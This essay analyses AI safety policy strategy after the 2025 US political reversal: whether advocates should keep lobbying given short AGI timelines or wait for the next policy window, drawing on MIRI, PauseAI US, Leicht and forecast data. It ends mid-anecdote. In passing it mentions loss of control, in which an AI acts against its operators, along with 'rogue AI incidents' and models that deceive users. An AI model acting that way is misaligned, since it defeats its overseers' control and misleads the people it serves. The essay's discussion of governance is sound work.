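# Exit conditions for AI safety policy work: short timelines versus political opportunity

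## The turn to policy after ChatGPT and the reversal of 2025

AI safety policy work tries to get governments to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence through laws, public bodies that test AI models, or agreements with other states. The field was small until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next two years, many people and organisations that had treated AI risk mainly as a technical problem moved effort into policy. Some said that slower approaches would not finish before dangerous systems arrived, others said that governments had begun to listen, and many said both. Both reasons supported policy work as long as governments listened. In early 2025 the US government largely stopped listening, and the two reasons then seemed to support opposite decisions. If time is short, advocates should keep pushing because they may not get a later chance, but if they took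 up policy work because officials were receptive, they should step back and save money and goodwill for the next opening.

A *timeline* is a person's or organisation's estimate of when transformative or smarter-than-human AI will arrive, and "short" here means within about five years. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters more often ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most or all of the mental work humans do, and their definitions differ a good deal. A *policy window* is a limited period when decision-makers are unusually open to acting on an issue. An *exit condition* is a change in circumstances after which an organisation should stop or cut back a strategy, given its own reason for pursuing it. On the face of it, a group that does policy work because time is short (timeline-driven)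 should ease off if AI turns out to be further away, and a group that does it because officials are receptive (opportunity-driven) should ease off when officials lose interest.

Before the reversal, the policy analyst Anton Leicht asked in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) whether safety advocates had moved too early. He answered that if they believed this was their only chance, they had not, and should probably have pushed harder. If they wanted to be in a strong position for later opportunities, he thought they perhaps had moved too early, because they had antagonised people they would need and lost credibility while securing little binding law.

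### The opening, 2023 and 2024

Public attention came first. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cites Pew polling that found 58 percent of US adults had heard of ChatGPT within four months of its release. In March 2023 a widely publicised open letter called for a pause on training more powerful systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

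Governments acted that autumn. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government. The G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that focused heavily on reducing risk. On 1 November the UK opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. The UK had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on such models, which became its AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute at the summit. Both institutes tested models and wrote guidance but did not regulate, and the American one worked with companies that had signed up voluntarily. Japan, Canada and South Korea announced plans for similar bodies, and by late 2024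 the institutes had formed an international network.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned to policy for both reasons. It had worked for some twenty years on the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend), but in January 2024 it made policy and communications its top focus (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explained that its staff had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to halt frontier development for a very long time. The first reason concerns time and the second politics, and nothing in 2024 required MIRI to say how much weight it gave each.

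### The closing, from late 2023 to mid-2025

Some of the political opportunity had closed well before the change of US president. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, about eighteen months after proposing that the Act cover them. Kraus connects France's reversal to Mistral, a French AI startup. Its co-founder Cédric O, who had been the government's digital affairs secretary, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. The Act still passed in 2024 with the rules for general-purpose models included.

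California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and made them liable for catastrophic harm if they failed to. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Leicht thought the fight had done lasting damage, because critics had kept opposing the bill even after its sponsors made substantive concessions, and would enter the next fight already knowing one another and which arguments worked.

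The federal government then turned away from AI safety within about a month. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley summit, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone says the change in the summit's name from "Safety" to "Action" is perhaps the best illustration of how far interest had shifted. Axios reported that staff of the US AI Safety Institute were not invited to Paris. Neither the United States nor the UK signed the summit's closing declaration.

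Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that revoking the order did not abolish the US institute. The revocation did leave the institute exposed, however. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February. On 19 February reporters learned of a plan to fire as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 people at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The plan targeted workers still on probation, who made up most of the institute's staff because it was so new. It was unclear at the time whether the administration objected to the institute's work or simply found these people the easiest to dismiss, and Axios left the question open. However, Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, had praised the agency's AI work at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted the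 world to follow American standards.

The institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the centre would do much of the same work, including evaluating models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. The announcement left out loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators and they cannot stop it. Many of the organisations that had moved into policy were most concerned about this risk.

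Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute a few days after the Paris summit. The institute said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. As Kraus says, this was a retreat from pledges made in 2023. But the change was mild for groups that worried mainly about catastrophe, because they had never depended much on the institute's bias work.

### Which doors closed, and which had never opened

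The greatest loss of political opportunity was at the White House, which had been a source of safety rules and a sponsor of international ones. The Biden administration had supplied much of the basis for the G7 code, promoted the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI, and opened talks with China that produced an understanding on keeping AI out of nuclear decisions. Kraus judges that these efforts fizzled or lost priority in 2025. The G7 leaders' statement on AI that June did not include the word "safety". Congress had spent 2023 and 2024 exploring AI legislation, but spent part of 2025 considering whether to stop the states from passing their own. The European Commission withdrew a planned directive on AI liability.

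Advocates still had a fair number of other places to work. CAISI and its British counterpart kept testing models, and state legislatures kept passing AI laws. The EU's AI Act remained in force, although Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in its rollout and American officials lobbied against it. Government-backed scientific work also continued, including the International AI Safety Report and an effort at the UN to set up an expert panel. Kraus calls such cases increasingly the exception, which seems a fair description of the trend.

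Some of the policies that safety advocates wanted had poor prospects even before 2025. No comprehensive federal law on frontier AI came close to passing under Biden. The UK government kept postponing its own bill, under both parties. No group of states negotiated anything like the halt that MIRI hoped for. In December 2024, before the events in Washington, Leicht already doubted that two years of advocacy had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely. The size of the shock in 2025 therefore depended on a group's strategy. Groups that had built their work around advising federal agencies lost a great deal in a few weeks, while those that wanted a binding statute or a treaty saw their already poor prospects worsen.

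The advice to wait for the next policy window assumes that there will be one, so the reasons for the reversal also matter. If the main cause was one administration's preferences, a new president or a change of mind could undo it. Kraus attributes much of the reversal to the change of administration but thinks it cannot be the only cause, and the French case supports him. Competition with China, industry lobbying and AI's growing commercial success were all factors before November 2024, and none depends on who is president.

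### How timelines moved

Over the same years, forecasters' expected dates for AGI moved much closer, though not steadily. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with strong track records, gave a 31 percent chance of AGI by 2030 and reached 50 percent only at 2041. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 a year later. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that the same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years later than 2047, although the two targets sound almost the same. Even with the definition fixed, the wording of the question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

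Comparing different forecasters' dates is therefore less informative than following one forecaster over time. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are good subjects because they have published their changes of mind in detail. Both worked on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 with 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI and their medians somewhat later. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their medians up to January 2026, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves both about a year and a half earlier.

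The forecasting site Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions, has for years run a question on the first general AI system. The question's definition of such a system also requires some robotics. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) includes the median forecasts for January 2022 and June 2025, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* includes the one for December 2024. The median for February 2026 comes from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

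| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) | 2055 (January) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | – |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | 2031 |
| April to June 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2033 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – |
| January to February 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | April 2033 |
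| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | – |

Lifland's median forecast fell by nineteen years between mid-2022 and April 2025, then rose by four before the end of the year. He attributes the first part of that rise partly to corrections to the group's forecasting model, and the second to early results from its replacement. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. Their forecasts shortened again in early 2026, mostly because AI coding agents had improved faster than either man expected.

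The largest recent change came in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Three months earlier, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had shortened their timelines only slightly. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they later inferred. In response to METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher, good enough that a company would rather keep it than its whole human research staff, will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar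 work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

Not everyone has moved that far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worries that some people are overreacting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a much later date. In April and May 2026, the median expert on its panel gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in that case expected it in 2050. The survey predates the METR report, and the panel may have underestimated near-term progress. Its experts expected AI to handle software tasks of about 3.4 hours, at 80 percent reliability, by the end of 2026, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

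### Why early 2025 is a useful test

In 2023, short timelines and political opportunity were both reasons to expand policy work. Estimates of the time left were shortening and governments were becoming more receptive, so we cannot tell which reason led an organisation to expand. Early 2025 was different because federal interest collapsed within weeks, with no comparable change in how much time people thought was left.

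Not all timeline estimates shortened as the political opportunity closed. Lifland's shortened by a year, but Kokotajlo's lengthened by a year in February, the month of Vance's speech, and the Metaculus median moved two years later between December and June. The views of the leading companies' heads are harder to interpret. *AI 2027* says the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all predicted AGI within five years, yet in June Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told an interviewer that there was maybe a 50 percent chance in the next five to ten years. Anthropic expected what it calls powerful AI by early 2027, a prediction that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged unlikely.

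These movements were still small compared with the fall since 2022, and the time remaining can shrink even when the forecast date moves a year later. Kokotajlo's median was between four and five years away in December 2022 and about three years away in February 2025. People who had gone into policy because time was short had no less reason to be there after Vance's speech than before it, but those who had gone in because Washington was receptive had lost that reason, at least in Washington.

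Short timelines and political opportunity can be clearly separated as reasons for policy work only for a brief period, roughly January to the summer of 2025. By November, both AI Futures medians were at least two years later than in April and the White House was still unreceptive, so a group that cut its policy work then could have done so for either reason. In late 2026 both reasons favour policy work, because timelines have shortened sharply and Congress has serious AI bills before it. The test also depends on what each organisation believed. A group whose staff shared the surveyed researchers' median of 2047 probably never thought time was short, so if it stayed in Washington through 2025, it must have had another reason.

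## The case for staying when governments lose interest

Advocates who kept pushing for AI safety policy after early 2025 did not have to believe that they would probably succeed. Their argument compares policy with the other things they could be doing. At its strongest, it goes like this:

1. AI that could kill or permanently disempower everyone may arrive before governments next become receptive.
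2. Technical work on making such AI safe will probably not be ready by then.
3. So even a small chance of preventing disaster through policy beats what the alternatives offer.
4. A hostile government makes that chance smaller, but policy still comes out ahead of the alternatives.

The conclusion is to keep doing policy work through the bad years.

An example with invented numbers shows how much room the fourth premise leaves. Suppose an advocate gives policy work a 5 percent chance of preventing catastrophe under a friendly government, and technical research a 1 percent chance. If a hostile government cuts the chance for policy work to 2 percent, policy work is still the better choice, even though its chance has fallen by more than half. Research would become the better choice only if that chance fell by more than four-fifths, to below 1 percent.

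This comparison considers whether a whole plan would succeed, but an organisation has to ask how much its own next year of work would add. A treaty campaign might gain almost nothing from one more think tank, while a thinly staffed research field might gain a lot. The comparison also leaves out the option of waiting for the next political opening. Only the first premise counts against waiting, so the advocate has to estimate dates as well as odds.

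### MIRI's two reasons

MIRI's January 2024 strategy update contains most of this argument. It came out a year before the reversal, so the argument cannot have been invented afterwards as an excuse for staying. MIRI wrote, in nearly the same words as the third premise, that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

The update adds detail to both of MIRI's reasons for the move, its pessimism about solving alignment in time and its hope that governments might act. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and these staff now thought it more plausible that people could build world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. The public had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. A *TIME* article by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky calling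 for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's highest-traffic page for a week. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, attended a Senate forum that Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

MIRI says in the update that it already had short timelines. In a fall 2023 poll of most of its researchers, reported in a footnote, the median estimate of the time until AGI was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. The majority said less than ten years, and one outlier at 52 years pulled the mean up.

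Nine years is longer than the five or so that usually count as short. A nine-year median counted from late 2023 falls in late 2032, more than three years after the next US president takes office in January 2029. If political openings follow presidential elections, the typical MIRI researcher should have expected at least one more chance at an opening before AGI. This weakens the first premise but does not refute it. Someone whose median is nine years away can still think AGI quite likely within four, and the same footnote calls AGI in only a few years "a very live possibility". MIRI takes a more urgent view in *The Problem*, a later statement, where it says it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

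MIRI's history suggests that political opportunity, more than pessimism about research, prompted its turn to governments, because the pessimism came at least two years earlier. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now its president, wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". A year later Yudkowsky called the outlook incredibly grim. MIRI still spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting some research on a smaller scale and writing up its views. It did not turn to governments then because the obstacles to an international agreement seemed so large that it had more hope in a technical solution. It changed its mind in 2023, after the public response. But GPT-4 came out in the same months and deepened the pessimism of some staff, so greater pessimism may also have contributed.

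However, an organisation can enter policy for one reason and stay for another. In the update, MIRI already considered what it should do if policymakers turned out not to be receptive, and wrote that the period might still be critical for setting precedents and laying groundwork.

The communications strategy that followed in May 2024 made MIRI less dependent on political goodwill. MIRI wrote that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development would prevent disaster, and that "the clock is ticking". Several people had advised it to be more diplomatic and build up credibility. It declined, partly because many other groups were already doing this, and accepted that officials might take it less seriously or stop inviting it in the short term. Because MIRI had already accepted that risk, it had less to lose if a government stopped listening, which makes the fourth premise easier for it to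 accept than for a group that mainly advises federal agencies. In December 2024, after Trump's election, MIRI kept to the strategy and reported having about two years of reserves.

Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed with the choice in a footnote to the January update. Thiergart accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. This research would support regulation, for example by working out how safety standards could use measurements properly. Its audience would be government scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. Thiergart expected more from influencing those companies and building a scientific consensus than from "hoping for substantial regulatory success" within one to three years.

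This dissent challenges the third premise because it adds an option besides lobbying and solving alignment. Research on standards does not require anyone to solve alignment by a deadline, and AI companies can use it when Congress will not. Thiergart's doubts about quick regulatory success have also proved fairly accurate in Washington.

### Little time or a hard problem

Researchers may fail to solve alignment in time because time is short or because the problem is very hard. Yudkowsky thinks the difficulty matters more. In *I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands would get* (2023), he wrote that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would not be enough. He argued that people would first have to enhance human intelligence, because today's institutions cannot tell real alignment research from bogus work.

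Soares's account is different. A MIRI staff member, replying to comments on the MIRI update, quoted an earlier essay in which Soares described alignment as a fairly normal scientific problem, perhaps somewhat trickier than most. He was pessimistic because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts, and he expected that most people would not see the need until it was too late. On this account, extra years could help a good deal if researchers spent them on the right questions. The difference may matter less in practice than it seems, because according to the January update, both men thought that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of cognitive ability.

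The same staff member said that without the premise "we won't crack open alignment in time", they would be much less keen on government intervention. They added that major progress on alignment would be a real reason to have less confidence in a shutdown. Such progress is an exit condition that doesn't depend on who is in the White House.

Yudkowsky's view of how hard alignment is explains well why MIRI gave up research as its main work, but it explains much less well why MIRI should keep lobbying Washington in a bad year. If alignment would take fifty years, MIRI has little reason to return to technical research whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. But if AGI were 25 years away, MIRI could wait out one hostile administration, or several, and still have time to campaign for a halt. The most direct reason not to wait is a short timeline. Support for a treaty may also take decades to build,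 in which case advocates should start early even if AGI is far off.

Some readers of the update rejected the second premise outright. One thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. By this commenter's count, only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches, and many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein dropped the idea of absolute rest. The commenter has a fair point that so few attempts are weak evidence about whether the problem can be solved. But breakthroughs sometimes come suddenly, and that is no reason to expect one before a particular deadline.

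A firm view on how hard alignment is does not settle the strategy. Herd argues in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that if alignment is very hard, people must shut AI development down, and if it is less hard, they should mainly work on alignment. A commenter replies that someone could expect disaster and still think that governments would make it more likely, while someone else could think the danger moderate and want governments to end the race between companies. This seems right, because the third premise requires a belief about what governments would do with their power, and an estimate of how hard alignment is cannot provide one.

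### PauseAI US and the argument from opposition

PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbies for a pause in frontier AI development, has a reason to stay that barely depends on timelines. When asked what a second Trump administration, with its likely emphasis on national security and competition with China, would mean for the group, director Holly Elmore said its next actions would be the same whoever was in office. She said it would keep protesting and lobbying for its proposal, while adjusting its lobbying to whoever had influence and its educational work to new misconceptions.

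The questioner had suggested that the new climate would make the group's message harder to get across. Elmore thought this made it more important to be there, because AI companies and their investors would be fighting for public opinion and the safety side needed representation. Elmore contrasted this with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. In Elmore's view, its members tend to leave a cause for an easier one when the work becomes hard. Elmore named one condition under which PauseAI US would do something else: grassroots protest and lobbying becoming impossible.

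PauseAI US could give this answer even if AGI were thirty years away. Its exit condition is also very hard to meet, because an administration can ignore protesters for four years without making protest impossible. In practice, a loss of political interest would never lead the group to stop.

A hostile climate can make some policy work more valuable, which strengthens the argument. In 2025, when Congress considered stopping states from passing AI laws, advocates who had left Washington would have been poorly placed to oppose the plan. The fourth premise counts the falling chance of winning new safety rules but not the rising value of defending old ones. However, badly needed work can still achieve very little, and Elmore's answer gives no way to tell when this has happened.

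### Groundwork for a later incident

MIRI argues that policy work is useful even when governments have lost interest, because policymakers and voters might become more alarmed later, for example after a major AI disaster that fell short of extinction. They could then build on existing precedents and plans. In the January update, for example, MIRI wanted governments that would not agree to a moratorium to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field if they later decided to.

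Elmore argues that an alarming event changes someone's mind only if that person already believes such an event would show that AI is dangerous, quickly recognises it as that kind of event, and sees an obvious next step. If this is right, advocates cannot simply wait for a disaster, because much of the persuasion has to happen beforehand.

A hostile government blocks some kinds of groundwork more than others. Advocates can draft a treaty or explain the risk to congressional staff under any administration, and MIRI (2025) wrote of preparing "shovel-ready packages" for concerned politicians. But a working off switch needs laws and probably some way of tracking AI chips. Only governments can provide those, and an uninterested government is unlikely to.

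Attention did return quickly in 2026. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a September commentary, describes people increasingly admitting that they thought AI might kill everyone, until Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic turned the trend into an "avalanche". MIRI had kept up its call for a global halt, as its *Announcing* (2026) shows, and was still there to respond. MIRI now says on its website that the global conversation on AI has begun, and credits the resignation, a series of rogue AI incidents, and calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees. This supports the claim that interest can return suddenly, after events that advocates did not plan. It is much weaker evidence that the earlier groundwork helped, because these events might have drawn the same attention without it.

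The groundwork argument is also in tension with the first premise. Groundwork is useful only if another opening comes before AI escapes control, and according to the first premise, it may not. The two are compatible as long as the premise is only that another opening may not come, since an advocate can prepare for one without being sure of it. But an advocate who expects another opening could also prepare for it quietly, with a small staff and few public fights, so groundwork is a good reason to stay in the field but a weaker reason to keep campaigning at full strength.

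### Whether the argument ever tells anyone to stop

One objection is that if policy only has to beat other poor options, an organisation could fail every year and still conclude that it should carry on. A sympathetic outsider wrote in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* that the plan seems absurd on the surface. MIRI wants to stop AGI research entirely and knows that it will probably fail.

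A reader of MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal asked which past projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, and what they implied about future ones. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI tries unusual things that each have a small chance of working and does not justify every one exhaustively. The employee counted the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a clear success, and said an earlier research push had been the right bet even though it had produced essentially nothing.

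A long shot that fails was not necessarily a mistake, but little can be learned from the failure. Suppose a campaign has a 5 percent chance of winning a treaty within ten years, spread evenly. It would have a 99 percent chance of winning no treaty in its first two years, compared with 100 percent for a hopeless campaign. Two years without a treaty is therefore very weak evidence of which kind of campaign it is, so the organisation running it has to rely on intermediate signs. MIRI reported in late 2025 that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive, but conceded that it remained to be seen how far this would lead to action. Such signs are useful, but the people reporting them have a stake in the conclusion.

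But the objection goes too far if it means nothing could change the conclusion. Major progress on alignment would undermine the second premise, and a better plan would undermine the third. A much longer timeline would make waiting reasonable for anyone whose case rests on the first premise.

Advocacy could also do harm, and how much this matters depends on how bad the outlook already is. The outsider puts MIRI's estimate of doom at about 99 percent. At that level, a campaign that backfires can lower humanity's chance of survival by at most one percentage point. Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent has far more to lose from a backlash. One commenter on the January update thought there was about a 50 percent chance that alignment failure would cause doom, and considered this more than enough to justify a pause. But they worried that mistakes by an overconfident MIRI could discredit everyone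 else who called for one. Advocates who want the same policy can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to press it on a hostile government.

MIRI has also abandoned a major effort before. When it gave up its main research push in 2020, it had no better plan, and Soares described it as regrouping and searching for plans that might still work. Evidently, MIRI preferred searching to continuing work in which its leaders had too little hope. MIRI did not say in its January 2024 update how little hope in policy would lead it to do the same again.

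## The case for stepping back until the next opening

The case for stepping back rests on the claim that governments make major changes on any one issue only occasionally. Between those times, even good advocates mostly cannot force a decision, but they can use up their *political capital*, the goodwill, credibility and relationships they need to win one later. If a better opening is likely to come in time, an advocate facing an uninterested government should use as little political capital as possible and prepare for that opening.

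### Why policy windows open and shut

The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of the US federal government. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), Kingdon described three "streams" that run largely separately. Major change needs all three to come together at once. In the problem stream, attention jumps from issue to issue, often after a crisis. In the policy stream, academics, congressional staff and interest groups slowly revise proposals until they seem workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. In the politics stream, an election or a swing in the national mood gives decision-makers a motive to act. Kingdon rejected the usual picture of policymaking, in which officials identify a problem, ask for options and choose the best one.

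Attention can shift in days, while a serious proposal may take years, so specialists have to write proposals before anyone asks for them. Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* takes several reasons from Kingdon's book: the crisis passes, the problem seems fixed, a key official leaves, no single proposal prevails, or people come to think the issue won't progress.

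In these terms, the US reversal of early 2025 was mainly a change in politics. A new president and new officials took office, while the evidence about AI risk stayed much the same. Because a lack of evidence had not closed the window, another report on the danger was unlikely to reopen it by itself.

Kingdon wrote that between windows, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". While they waited, the people he described circulated papers, took officials to lunch, testified at hearings, and drafted and pushed bills. His theory gives advocates a reason to stop expecting a decision soon and to stop devoting heavy resources to getting one, but not a reason to leave Washington.

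### Leicht's argument that advocates moved too early

Leicht's December 2024 essay is the closest published version of this argument in AI safety. Leicht thought the political window after ChatGPT had opened before most of the really harmful capabilities existed, so advocates asked for rules about future systems, such as models that could help with large cyberattacks or deceive their users. He accepted that plenty of strong evidence pointed to these risks, but doubted that this was the time to regulate them. Such rules create paperwork and reporting duties immediately, while their benefit is preventing some later disaster. Nobody's life gets noticeably better in the meantime, which makes the rules easy to attack.

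Democracies do sometimes accept costs of this kind. Fehsenfeld (2021) cites a study by Jacobs of ten pension reform decisions in four countries. In many of these decisions, governments imposed costs on voters early to keep benefits stable in the long run. But voters know what a pension is and expect to draw one, whereas the dangers of future AI were much harder to picture in 2023.

Leicht also worried about warnings that do not come true. To win strict rules on systems that do not exist yet, advocates have to describe vividly what those systems might do. Policy groups usually hedged these descriptions carefully, but short meetings and press coverage left out the hedges, and people remembered the frightening scenarios. His example is AI-assisted pathogen design, which some decision-makers came to see as much more urgent than it was. When later studies suggested that the AI of the time posed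 limited biological risk, advocates who had relied on the example lost credibility. Even if such a warning is wrong only about the date, officials who heard it too early may be slower to believe the next one.

Alliances also caused political problems for safety advocates. In Europe, advocates mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. To save the bill at the last minute, they ended up on the same side as a broad civil-society coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and right-wing parties. In California, SB 1047 had the endorsement of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which opponents could easily portray as simply wanting less AI. Leicht conceded that the Californian case was less clear, because the bill had sincere supporters across the political spectrum. Advocates also backed testing requirements that the leading AI companies favoured, and critics accused them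 of helping those companies capture their regulator.

Leicht favoured putting more effort into government institutions, especially the AI safety institutes. Founding one provokes much less organised opposition than passing a law, and its staff can spend the quiet years building expertise and a reputation. He expected their recommendations to have a lot of influence at the next political opening.

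Events since then only partly support this advice. The American institute survived 2025, but under a new name and with no mention of loss of control in the announcement of its new role. The EU's AI Act, which Leicht thought had used up a lot of goodwill, stayed in force. How hard a gain is to undo may matter more than whether it is an institution or a law. An administration can rename an institute and change its priorities on its own, while repealing the Act would take a new vote of EU legislators. Leicht did want advocates to get the institutes written into law, but in the United States that would have required Congress to act.

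### If 2023 was the only chance

Leicht's criticism applied only to advocates who expected more political openings. Those who believed this was "the only shot" should arguably "have gone more all in". He also assumed that AI would become dangerous fairly smoothly, with medium-sized harms along the way to raise the alarm. He accepted that his view is less persuasive if capabilities jump so suddenly that no big warning comes first.

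A short timeline is not enough to refute Leicht's argument. Someone who expects transformative AI in three years can still accept it if a frightening incident is likely in that time and the government is likely to respond. They would have less reason to accept it if they had a twenty-year timeline but expected no warning before the disaster.

Stepping back can make sense even when the next window is uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 2 percent chance of passing a strong law if it pushes now, but would use up its political capital trying. In a proper window, its chance would be 10 percent. Waiting is better if the group thinks such a window is more than 20 percent likely to come in time. In 2023, however, a window was already open. If an all-out push that year had an 8 percent chance of success, waiting would have been better only if another window was more than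 80 percent likely. Leicht could answer that advocates will do far better once the dangers are tangible, which would lower the 80 percent threshold. Even so, stepping back in 2025 required much weaker assumptions than holding back in 2023 would have.

The calculation assumes that a group can save its effort for later. A group can save money, and it can keep much of its goodwill with officials who stay in politics. But it can't save an experienced lobbyist's time, and staff it lays off may not come back.

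In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (early 2026), Leicht expected deadlock in the US Congress until the November midterms, because Democrats could get a better deal by waiting. He thought a brief opening might follow once the new Congress took its seats in January 2027, and close when the presidential primaries began around the end of that year. He advised safety advocates to play defence until the opening came and to work out proposals tied to issues voters already cared about, such as child safety and jobs.

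But after METR's estimate of November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. For anyone who shares that forecast, the opening after the midterms may be the last useful one. If so, by Leicht's own condition, they should commit fully.

### Work to do in the meantime

Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, describes three options for advocates when a government is not interested. One is to try to raise interest by giving decision-makers or the public better arguments. This assumes that people would care more if they knew more, which she thinks is reasonable up to a point.

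Policy workers can also treat the level of political interest as fixed and look for policies that reduce AI risk while serving something the government already wants. A government that wants growth might pay for AI-assisted vaccine development, which would also help against engineered pathogens. One that cares about national security might want experts who can track AI capabilities. Almost any government has reason to prepare for an AI-enabled attack on power or water supplies.

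Advocates can accept that interest in AI safety rises and falls, and write blueprints for regulation that no legislature would pass today. An AI incident or a change within government could make those blueprints useful at short notice.

Whittlestone insists that any overlap with other goals be genuine, and warns against passing off safety policies as something else. Leicht also criticised reframing in 2025. In *Policy windows for the environment*, Rose, Mukherjee and colleagues describe a case of real overlap. The RSPB, a British bird charity, had long campaigned on conservation grounds for the EU to ban the trade in wild birds, without success. When avian flu began to threaten people, the charity presented the ban as a way to protect human health, and officials became much more receptive.

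For periods when no window is open, Rose and colleagues recommend patiently repeating the argument and asking for small changes that later campaigns can build on. In 1949, for example, British law created "sites of special scientific interest". The label was uncontroversial because it did not oblige local planners to do anything. Parliament later strengthened it step by step, and damaging such a site intentionally or recklessly is now an offence. This history is a good argument for modest early wins, but the process took decades.

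Whittlestone would ideally have advocates do all three kinds of work at once. She thinks a single organisation is unlikely to manage this, so groups would have to coordinate. A group that stops lobbying to write blueprints is therefore still doing policy work, and whether it should switch depends partly on who else is still lobbying.

### A proposal that was ready in 1991

When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over a million people working at its nuclear facilities. Some of the weapons or experts seemed bound to end up with terrorists or hostile states. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Open Philanthropy's 2020 explanation of its AI policy spending, describes the response. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force, which produced a report on the Soviet arsenal by Ash Carter and others at Harvard. In November 1991,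 shortly before the report came out, Carnegie's president arranged for the authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican.

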